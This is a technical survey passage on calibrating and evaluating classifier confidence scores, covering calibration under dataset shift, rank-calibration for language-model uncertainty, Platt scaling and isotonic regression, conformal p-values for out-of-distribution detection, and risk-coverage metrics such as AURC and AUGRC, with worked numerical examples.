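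Whether calibration measures apply to a number depends on what people claim it means. A raw score becomes subject to them when someone uses labelled data to fit a conversion from the score to a probability. I would not call this distinction arbitrary, since the claim can turn out to be false.

### What happens to class probabilities under shift

Class probabilities have often failed this kind of check once the inputs change. The standard reference is the 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who divided the existing methods into three families:

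- methods that model only p(y|x), the class probabilities given the input
- methods that model the joint distribution p(y, x), which also covers how common each input is
- methods that add an OOD detector to p(y|x), along with related work on classifiers that abstain

"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" compares only methods that model p(y|x), because different families of methods make different assumptions about the data, which makes a fair comparison hard. Some OOD detectors, for instance, rely on a known set of OOD inputs or on training with a none-of-the-above class. This reason is separate from whether a score is on a probability scale, but the restriction also means that every method in the comparison outputs class probabilities, so ECE, log loss and the Brier score apply to all of them.

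The methods Ovadia and colleagues tested included the uncorrected network, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten separately trained networks, Bayesian methods that learn a distribution over a network's weights, and dropout, which averages many runs with random units switched off. They rotated and moved handwritten digits, and distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways at five intensities. They also used newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online advertisements, and replaced categories at random in the advertising records.

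Accuracy and the quality of the probabilities fell for every method as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, fitted on unshifted data, had a low ECE under small shifts but a significantly higher one under larger shifts. On photographs it still did much better than no correction, though ensembles and dropout tended to do better. On shifted digits, nearly every method except the uncorrected network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling. On the advertisements, temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than no correction.

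Ensembles did best on most of the data, and their lead generally grew as the shift got stronger. Their extra size doesn't seem to explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong shifts. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. On the digits, stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, was the most robust, but it was difficult to get working on larger problems.

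These results are now mostly out of date as a guide to choosing a method, because the image networks were small or medium-sized by current standards and trained from scratch, and most of the shifts were artificial. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners for mammograms and different stains for tissue slides. Ensembles still improved calibration under shift, as did starting from a foundation model (a large network already trained on broad data). Combining the two gave the best results.

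Temperature scaling did much better than its reputation suggests when Roschewitz and colleagues added texture images, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used to fit it. The number of added images was about a tenth of the size of the calibration set. For single models, this gave the most consistent calibration under shift. It was at least as good as a recent method that uses the energy of the logits to set a separate temperature for each input. That method also uses texture images, and after accounting for this, the researchers found no significant difference between the corrections.

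The improvement often came with worse calibration on unshifted inputs, probably because no class is right for a texture, so including textures raises the fitted temperature and lowers confidence on all inputs. In ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before combining the networks worked best.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models that classify satellite images. For one model under moderate cloud, applying a temperature fitted on clear images changed the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403, and ensembles helped only partly. Under the heaviest cloud, temperature scaling increased ECE but still reduced log loss, so whether it appears to help can depend on the measure. The paper's conclusion that corrections after training can't really fix calibration under shift is fair for a temperature fitted only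 on clean data, but too broad given what Roschewitz and colleagues achieved with textures.

### Rank-calibration

Researchers who study language models often have to judge scores that aren't on a probability scale. A free-text answer doesn't come from a short list of classes, so they use measures such as negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the generated text, and semantic entropy, which reflects how much the meaning varies between several sampled answers. Huang and colleagues found semantic entropies above 100 for GPT-3.5 on a set of trivia questions, while two other measures were limited by definition to values between 0 and 1, so ECE can't compare them.

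AUROC can be applied to a raw score, but only if each answer is marked right or wrong. Many tests instead grade an answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer, so researchers have to choose a passing grade. Negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other measures when the passing grade was below 0.2, and best when it was above 0.8.

Huang and colleagues proposed rank-calibration to avoid both problems. Let U be the uncertainty of an answer and reg(u) the average correctness of answers with uncertainty u. The measure is rank-calibrated if, for every u,

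P(U ≤ u) = P(reg(U) ≥ reg(u))

An answer at the 10th percentile of uncertainty, for example, should be in the top 10% for expected correctness. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between the two sides. To estimate it, one sorts the answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size and compares the bins:

| Bin, from least to most uncertain | Average correctness | Share of other bins with lower uncertainty | Share of other bins with higher correctness | Difference |
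|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Bins 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, and the RCE is 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. Multiplying all the uncertainties by 1,000 would not change the RCE.

For answers that are either right or wrong, Huang and colleagues prove that rank-calibration is ordinary calibration that ignores the measure's scale. If a measure has a rank-calibration error (RCE) of zero, exactly one strictly decreasing function turns it into a calibrated confidence. Conversely, any strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence is rank-calibrated. When RCE and expected calibration error (ECE) are both above zero, neither determines the other. For any two values above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence measure has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

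The drawback of removing the scale is that only the order of the bins counts. Average correctness of 0.52, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 would also give an RCE of 0.10, although such a measure barely separates good answers from bad ones. A constant measure has an RCE of zero by definition, just as a constant 0.8 can have an ECE of zero. A continuous measure that is pure noise has a true RCE of 1/2, but the estimate will usually be lower because some bins land in the right place by chance. With 20 bins, the estimate would average about 0.35.

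Two later surveys, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), include RCE among their evaluation measures. (The similarly named rankECE of Chatterjee and Barber instead approximates the ECE of stated probabilities.) Ranking tests are still the norm for scores of this kind. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual evaluation for dozens of methods. It lists only ranking tests for most methods that compare several sampled answers, but calibration tests for all the Bayesian methods.

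In the most detailed follow-up, Walz and colleagues reanalysed Huang and colleagues' data with a measure they call the coefficient of monotone association (CMA). Among pairs of answers that differ in correctness, CMA measures how often the better answer has the lower uncertainty, giving more weight to pairs whose correctness ranks are far apart. It needs no cutoff for counting an answer as correct. A value of 0.5 corresponds to chance, and CMA equals AUROC when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Across 180 combinations of model, question set, uncertainty measure and grading method, CMA was only loosely related to RCE. The table combines results from the two papers for Llama-2-7b-chat, with the same grading method throughout.

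| Question set | Uncertainty measure | RCE (lower is better) | CMA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Negative log-likelihood | 0.024 | 0.750 |
| TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | 0.034 | 0.777 |
| NQ-open | Negative log-likelihood | 0.167 | 0.554 |
| SQuAD | Negative log-likelihood | 0.052 | 0.559 |
| SQuAD | Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.177 | 0.423 |

Negative log-likelihood separates good answers from bad ones about equally well on NQ-open and SQuAD, but its RCE is three times as high on NQ-open. Disagreement on SQuAD has nearly the same RCE as negative log-likelihood on NQ-open, yet it ranks answers worse than chance. A low RCE is evidence that average correctness falls steadily as uncertainty rises, which matters when converting the measure into a probability. CMA or AUROC is better for choosing which answers to trust.

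## Turning a score into a probability

To convert a score into a probability, one needs labelled examples that played no part in training. Run the classifier on them, record the score of each prediction and whether it was right, and estimate for every value s

g(s) = P(correct | score = s)

This function exists for any score, whether it is a trust score, an energy score or a random number, and its values are always calibrated. For example, if g(s) is 0.8 only for scores of 1.7 and 5.2, then 80% of the predictions with each score are right, so 80% of all predictions with a converted value of 0.8 are right. But conversion adds no information. If the score is a random number, g(s) equals the classifier's accuracy for every s, so the result is calibrated but doesn't help separate right predictions from wrong ones.

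Every practical method of estimating g(s) assumes something about the shape of g, because most scores occur only once in the data and one right or wrong prediction isn't enough to estimate a probability.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

John Platt proposed his method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw outputs are not probabilities. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied isotonic regression to the same problem in 2002. The table shows both methods applied to ten held-out predictions with their trust scores.

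| Trust score | Prediction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | wrong | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.8 | wrong | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1.0 | right | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | wrong | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | right | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | right | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | wrong | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | right | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3.0 | right | 0.96 | 1 |
| 4.0 | right | 0.99 | 1 |

Platt scaling assumes that g is an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

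1. Write g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).
2. Start with a = 0. The best b then gives every prediction the overall accuracy, 0.6, and the average log loss is 0.67.
3. Adjust a and b together until the log loss stops falling. Here that happens at a = 1.94 and b = −2.68, where the log loss is 0.47.
4. Fix a and b, and use the same curve for every new trust score.

Isotonic regression assumes only that g never falls as the score rises:

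1. Sort the predictions by score and write 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average. The 1 and 0 at scores 1.0 and 1.2 both become 0.5.
3. Repeat until no value is higher than the next. The 1 and 0 at 1.8 and 2.0 average 0.5, which is below the 1 at 1.5, so all three become 0.67.
4. Give a new score the value of the block it falls in.

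Ten examples are far too few for either method, but they show how each can fail. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of 0 to any trust score up to 0.8, based on only two wrong predictions. If a new prediction with a score of 0.7 turns out to be right, its log loss is infinite. Platt scaling never reaches 0 or 1 here, but its curve may have the wrong shape.

The shape also depends on the scale of the score. Fitting the curve to the logarithm of the trust score would give different probabilities. Isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, so it would give the ten predictions the same values as before. The choice matters most for extreme scores. The fitted curve turns a trust score of 10 into a probability of 0.99999995, which ten examples are too few to justify.

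Platt scaling leaves the ranking unchanged as long as a is positive, so the AUROC of the ten scores is 0.83 before and after. Isotonic regression creates ties, which raise the AUROC on these ten predictions to 0.90 because pairs in the wrong order now count as half correct. This increase comes from fitting and testing on the same data.

### One probability, not a distribution

Suppose the classifier predicts "cat" with a trust score of 2.0, and Platt scaling converts that score to a 0.77 probability that "cat" is correct. Platt scaling doesn't split the remaining 0.23 among dog, truck and "none of these", so its output can't replace the classifier's list of class probabilities.

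Like the MSP, though, the number concerns whether the prediction is right, so one can compare the two using any measure for forecasts of a yes-or-no event, including ECE, log loss and squared error.

Jaeger and colleagues did this for many confidence scores. They applied Platt scaling to the scores that can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and measured the ECE of all of them, on familiar images and under several kinds of shift. These are some of the results for a vision transformer:

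| Test images | MSP | Max-Logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as new classes | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers as new classes | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Animals photographed by camera traps | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Camera traps, with new classes | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

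Mahalanobis distance had a lower ECE than the MSP in every row, and Max-Logit did about as well or better in most. But Jaeger and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair, because the MSP already lies between 0 and 1 and so received no Platt scaling. This may explain some or all of its disadvantage. The experiment shows that such scores can be converted and then tested like any other probability, but not that they make better probabilities than a corrected MSP.

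Given this result, the claim that trust scores and OOD scores cannot be compared with class probabilities holds only for raw scores, whose scale is arbitrary. After conversion, they can be compared, but only as estimates of the probability that the prediction is right. The comparison evaluates a score together with its fitted map, so a poor result may be due to either.

In the test with house numbers, the Mahalanobis distance separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97.6%, but the probabilities converted from it were poorly calibrated. Their ECE was 0.60, only a little better than the 0.75 that a classifier would have had if it always stated a confidence of 1, since about three quarters of the test images were house numbers. The conversion curve was fitted to familiar images and gave the house numbers much too high a probability.

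### Why the probability of being OOD needs a base rate

One might prefer to convert an OOD score into the probability that an input is OOD. This takes more than a good detector. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, and the system receives 10,000 inputs:

| OOD inputs among the 10,000 | OOD inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that are OOD |
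|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 250 | 89% |

The detector is the same in every row, and only the base rate, the share of all inputs that are OOD, changes. In each row, 5% of familiar inputs set off an alarm, but the share of alarms that are false ranges from 11% to 93%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) distinguishes between these two rates.

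Bayes' rule gives the same answer for an exact score s:

P(OOD | s) / P(familiar | s) = [p(s | OOD) / p(s | familiar)] × [P(OOD) / P(familiar)]

An OOD input is eight times as likely to be flagged as a familiar one (40% versus 5%). If 1% of inputs are OOD, the odds that a flagged input is OOD are 8 × 1/99 = 0.081, a probability of 7%.

Held-out familiar images can supply only p(s | familiar). The other terms require examples of the OOD inputs that will occur in use and an estimate of how common they will be. The probability that a prediction is right also depends on these terms, because predictions for new classes are always wrong. Labelled examples already reflect the right base rate of OOD inputs if they are a random sample of what the system receives, but a clean test set implies a base rate of zero.

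### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value needs neither OOD examples nor a base rate, because it only compares a new input with familiar ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, work out its properties for outlier detection. For a score that is lower for less familiar inputs, the procedure is:

1. Train the classifier and fix the score.
2. Compute the score for n familiar inputs that were not used in training.
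3. For a new input, count the held-out scores that are as low as its own or lower.
4. Compute p = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

Suppose two of 99 held-out photographs have an energy score as low as the new one's. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03. A system that flags every input with p at or below 0.05 would flag the new photograph.

The false-alarm guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new photograph is also familiar, it and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Without ties, the new photograph is then equally likely to have the lowest score, the second lowest and so on. The system flags it if it has one of the five lowest scores, which happens with probability 5%. This argument holds for any score, so even a useless score gives valid p-values, although they rarely catch OOD inputs.

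This rule is close to the usual threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The difference is the added 1, which accounts for the limited number of held-out scores and makes the guarantee exact.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the held-out sets one might have drawn. With 99 held-out inputs, the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so some users will have a rate of 8% or more for as long as they keep the same set. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, but these catch fewer outliers.

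Sharing one held-out set also makes the p-values rise and fall together, which makes some statistical tests unreliable. One is Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues prove that, for large samples, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% level gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time if the batch is three times as large as the held-out set.

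The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, to a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The procedure doesn't need a base rate, because a batch with many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs has many small p-values and the threshold adapts to them. But the limit applies to the flagged group on average over batches, so it doesn't give the probability that any one input is OOD.

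Rare OOD inputs are hard to catch this way because a p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), however strange the input. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 held-out inputs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.10. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, which is small enough only if k is at least 10. If the batch contains ten OOD inputs and the score separates them perfectly, the procedure finds all ten. If it contains five, the procedure finds only 3% of them on average. A larger held-out set would raise that percentage, but a better score would not.

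The guarantee can also hide large differences between groups of familiar inputs. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) uses a Mahalanobis distance to judge objects that a detector has marked with boxes. In a simplified example, familiar objects average a distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and the average for unknown objects is 2 higher in both sizes. If half the boxes are small, a single threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 10% of the familiar objects in small boxes and none in large ones, and misses every unknown object in a large box. Ranking each box only against familiar boxes of its own size gives a 5% false-alarm rate for both sizes and raises the AUROC from 71% to 92%.

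A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of familiar inputs would get a score this low or lower. This differs from the probability that the input is familiar, which also depends on how OOD inputs score and on their base rate. If the detector in the table above flags inputs with p at or below 0.05 and 1% of inputs are OOD, 93% of the flagged inputs are familiar.

The p-value is not a class probability or a confidence either. Familiar inputs have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the classifier's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar inputs at every p-value. Reading the p-values as confidences would give an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.45, even though the p-values are correct. The p-value also doesn't refer to any class, unlike the sets of possible classes that Kaur and colleagues built with conformal prediction and trust scores.

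The proper check for p-values is whether they are spread evenly on new familiar inputs. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends this check and treats any departure from an even spread as direct evidence that exchangeability has failed. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which presents a method for screening emails, describes one way this can happen. Emails confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of legitimate emails, because some passed automatically while analysts or customers confirmed others. The paper also shows that if the distributions of legitimate emails in the held-out set and in use differ by ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.10, it could be as high as 15%.

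### Putting familiarity inside the class probabilities

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, take a different approach. They keep a full list of class probabilities but make it depend on how familiar the input is. With M classes,

P(y | x) = P(familiar | x) × P(y | x, familiar) + P(OOD | x) × 1/M

Suppose there are ten classes, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, and the input has a 0.2 probability of being familiar. The result for "cat" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27. The calculation multiplies every class's probability by 0.2 and adds 0.08, so the order of the classes, and therefore the prediction, stays the same.

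Outlier exposure trains a network towards the same mixture, but leaves the network to learn P(familiar | x) implicitly. Meinke and Hein compute it from two densities:

P(familiar | x) = p(x | familiar) / (p(x | familiar) + λ · p(x | OOD))

Here λ is the ratio of OOD to familiar inputs. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, fitted jointly with the classifier. Meinke and Hein acknowledge that such a mixture describes images crudely, but its behaviour far from the data is predictable. They require the OOD Gaussians to be wider than the familiar ones, so the OOD density falls more slowly than the familiar density far from the training data. There, P(familiar | x) approaches zero and every class probability approaches 1/M. This holds even if the classifier is a ReLU network whose own confidence approaches 1.

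They also prove an upper limit on the confidence for all images within a certain distance of a given image. In their tests, they altered noise images within regions where this limit was just 10% above 1/M. Every other OOD method they tried failed on at least one dataset by scoring some altered noise image as more familiar than the median real image.

The result of 0.27 depends on three assumptions about OOD inputs:

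- **Their labels.** The formula treats every class as equally likely for an OOD input. If the input shows a horse and no class is right, the probability that "cat" is correct is only 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The other 0.08 has no counterpart in reality.
- **Their appearance.** Meinke and Hein fitted the OOD density to 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, as a stand-in for all possible images. OOD inputs of another kind may get the wrong density.
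- **Their base rate.** They set λ to 1, as if half of all inputs were OOD. If only 1% were, the image in the example would have a probability of 0.96 of being familiar, and the result for "cat" would be 0.92 instead of 0.27.

They write that λ should in principle reflect the cost of overconfident predictions. Setting λ this way is reasonable for choosing a cautious system, but the output then no longer estimates how often the prediction is right.

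### Correcting class probabilities by distance

Density-aware calibration, or DAC, doesn't need a model of OOD inputs. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, start from temperature scaling and give each input its own temperature:

S(x) = w_0 + w_1·s_1 + … + w_L·s_L

Here s_l is the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example, measured in layer l. The method divides the logits by S(x) before the softmax. The layer weights must not be negative, so a larger distance can only lower the confidence. Tomani and colleagues fit the weights by minimizing the Brier score on held-out familiar images, then apply an ordinary correction such as temperature scaling to the result.

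Suppose the toy network uses one layer, with w_0 = 0.5 and w_1 = 2. A photograph with logits (3, 1, 0) at a typical distance of 0.25 gets a temperature of 1 and a confidence of 0.844. A blurred photograph with the same logits at a distance of 0.75 gets a temperature of 2 and a confidence of 0.629. Ordinary temperature scaling would give both photographs the same confidence, because it uses one temperature for every input.

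Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on images with 18 types of corruption. The table gives the ECE averaged over all types and every intensity from none to severe.

| Network and data | No correction | Temperature scaling | DAC and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 34.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 13.3% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
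| Xception, ImageNet | 30.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Across 12 networks and five standard corrections, adding DAC lowered the ECE in 59 of 60 cases, though sometimes by very little. For the vision transformer in the last row, temperature scaling alone raised the ECE, and adding DAC only brought it back to its original level. The best combination for that network, DAC with a more flexible form of temperature scaling, reached an ECE of 3.3%.

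The fitted weights were largest for a few of the earlier layers and always small for the logits. This supports the idea that the features contain information about errors that the class probabilities have lost. The gain for new classes was small. When Tomani and colleagues added photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, DAC raised the AUROC of DenseNet-169's confidence from 84.9% to 85.5%.

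Later methods apply the same idea to other tasks. *DATS* (2025) sets a temperature for each class in classifiers that learn new classes over time, based on the class's distance from the current task. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) corrects the confidences of 3D object detectors. It combines the classifier's confidence with a density estimate and fits isotonic regression to the resulting number. It also includes density-aware versions of temperature and Platt scaling. For ordinary image classifiers, Roschewitz and colleagues note that a correction based on the energy of the logits did best on corrupted images when combined with DAC, but that such methods still needed more testing on real-world shifts.

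DAC is fitted on held-out images that are all familiar, so it can learn only how errors increase between the nearest and the farthest of them. For a heavily corrupted image, it extends that trend in a straight line to larger distances. Tomani and colleagues' results suggest that this works for artificial corruptions, but it may not work for a new scanner that moves the features a long way without making the images any harder to classify.

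### When the inputs change

A fitted map g assigns one probability to each score s. The correct value of g(s) is the share of correct predictions among all inputs with that score, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes. For example, if horses start to arrive with the same scores as cats, the share of correct predictions at those scores falls. No function of the score could be calibrated both before and after this change, because it would need two different values at the same score.

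This weakness is severe for the trust score because the score can be high for an input far from every class. For example, the Platt curve fitted to the ten examples would give the earlier horse, which had a trust score of 4.3, a probability of 0.996.

Reweighting the held-out data can correct for some changes without new labels. The earlier classifier is right on 90% of sharp photographs and 70% of dim ones. If the share of dim photographs rises from half to three quarters, each dim held-out photograph should count 1.5 times and each sharp one 0.5 times. With 100 of each, the estimated accuracy is (1.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90) / 200 = 0.75 instead of 0.80.

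*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* lists the two conditions for this kind of reweighting: the relation between inputs and correct labels must stay the same, and the held-out data must include every kind of input that occurs in use. A change in how common the classes are needs a different procedure. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a weighted version of conformal p-values with similar conditions. They add that if only a few held-out inputs resemble the new ones, those few get very large weights and the results become unstable. No weighting of photographs of cats, dogs and trucks can account for horses, because none of the photographs shows a horse.

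More flexible maps, such as isotonic regression, don't solve the problem. Hekler and colleagues found that their advantage over temperature scaling shrank as image corruptions became more severe. Under severe corruption, some corrections left a network worse calibrated than no correction, most clearly for EVA, a large vision transformer. The newer networks they tested still had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones.

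A system can watch for signs that its map from scores to probabilities is out of date. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a method that keeps a running total, starting at 1, and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new conformal p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar inputs, the average multiplier is 1 and the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would take it from 1 to 125 and set off an alarm with a threshold of 100. The 1% limit requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier ones, which a single fixed held-out set doesn't guarantee. The method also can't detect a change in the inputs that doesn't affect the distribution of scores. If horses get the same scores as cats, the p-values stay evenly spread and the horses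 don't set off the alarm, even though the classifier is wrong about every horse.

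## Comparing scores and probabilities by the decisions they support

Someone who only has to decide which predictions to accept doesn't need to convert a score to a probability. They can compare an energy score with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), for example, by counting the errors among the predictions accepted using each. Which score does better still depends on which inputs the test contains and what counts as an error.

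### Risk–coverage curves

A single threshold gives one coverage and one error rate. Lowering the threshold from the highest score to the lowest gives a risk–coverage curve, where the risk is the selective risk, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. These are some points on the curve for the ten trust scores that illustrated Platt scaling:

| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all inputs |
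|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 2 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 4 | 40% | 40% |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. For these ten predictions it is 0.19. If all four errors had the lowest scores, it would be 0.11, the lowest value possible at this accuracy.

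Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it combines accuracy and ranking. AUROC measures only ranking, and methods that change the classifier are each tested on a different set of errors, so AUROC is a poor way to compare them. In their tests, ConfidNet ranked errors better than an MSP averaged over many dropout runs. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged MSP had the better (lower) AURC on CIFAR-100, at 67.0 against 72.7 (both multiplied by 1,000).

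Selective risk depends on which of several tied inputs the system accepts first, so the evaluation needs a rule for ordering tied inputs. *ShiftGuard* averages over random orders. Without a rule, a network whose MSP often rounds to 1 could get a different AURC each time someone shuffled the test images.

A deployed system uses only one point on the curve, and the position of that point is uncertain too. Rabanser and Papernot note that when a threshold is chosen on m held-out inputs to give coverage c, the actual coverage differs from c by on the order of √(c(1 − c)/m). For 80% coverage and 1,000 inputs, this is about 1.3 percentage points.

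### AUGRC, a correction to AURC

AURC gives a lot of weight to a few very confident errors. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unlimited data AURC is a weighted error rate. If an error has a higher score than a share G of all inputs, its weight is −ln(1 − G). This weight is 0.69 at the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit towards the top.

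Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace this to the denominator of selective risk, which is very small when the system accepts only a few predictions. They instead divide by the total number of inputs, as in the last column of the table above, and call the result the generalized risk. Its average over all coverages is the AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. The weight of an error is then G, which is never more than 1.

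They show the difference with three rankings of 20 predictions. Here is a similar example, in which position 1 is the most confident prediction:

| Ranking | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| B | 12, 13, 15 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
| C | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

C is worse than A in accuracy and AUROC, but its AURC is much better because A gets one of its most confident predictions wrong. That error would matter to someone who accepts only the most confident 5% of predictions, but few systems are that selective.

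AUGRC follows directly from accuracy (acc) and the AUROC for failures:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

The formula gives the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is misclassified and has the higher score. Suppose accuracy and AUROC are both 0.9. Both inputs are misclassified with probability 0.01, and the first has the higher score in half of these cases, which contributes 0.005. Only the first is misclassified with probability 0.09, and it has the higher score in a tenth of these cases, which contributes 0.009. The AUGRC is the sum, 0.014. At the same accuracy, random scores would give 0.05 and a perfect ranking would give 0.005.

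The formula also shows when improving the classifier lowers the AUGRC more than improving the score does. When accuracy and AUROC are both 0.9, the AUGRC is 0.014. Raising only AUROC to 0.95 lowers it to 0.0095, while raising only accuracy to 0.95 lowers it to 0.006.

The problem with AURC occurs in real data. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an option to abstain, with an entropy score averaged over dropout runs. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ranking but worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its risk–coverage curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the test set.

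Another common adjustment is excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* reports AUGRC as a secondary measure but mainly uses excess AURC, on the grounds that it is comparable between networks of different accuracy. Traub and colleagues cite evidence that excess AURC still depends on accuracy. Subtracting the best possible AUGRC from AUGRC leaves (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc), which also depends on accuracy, but by a known formula.

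### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC in FD-Shifts, a benchmark meant to cover the ways classifiers fail in practice. They trained classifiers on house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, camera-trap photographs of animals, tissue slides, and a set of 13 broad classes made from ImageNet. They tested each classifier on ordinary test images and, depending on the dataset, on corrupted images, unseen subclasses and new classes. An image from an unseen subclass still belongs to a class the classifier has learned. For example, a classifier that learned "large carnivores" from bears, leopards, tigers and wolves should also put a lion in that class.

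The comparison included the MSP, entropy, Max-Logit, versions of these averaged over dropout runs, and three learned scores, one of which was ConfidNet. For a vision transformer, it also included the Mahalanobis distance. It did not include the trust score.

Overall, as mentioned earlier, no method beat the softmax baselines. Either the plain MSP or its dropout average was best or close to best on every test except those with new classes. The learned scores struggled to beat simple baselines even on the datasets for which their inventors had proposed them. The results for the vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show how the order of two scores can change with the test:

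| Test images | MSP, AURC × 1,000 | Mahalanobis distance, AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen subclasses | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The numbers in different rows are not comparable, because every prediction for a new class is an error. If half the predictions on the test images are errors, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 153 on this scale.

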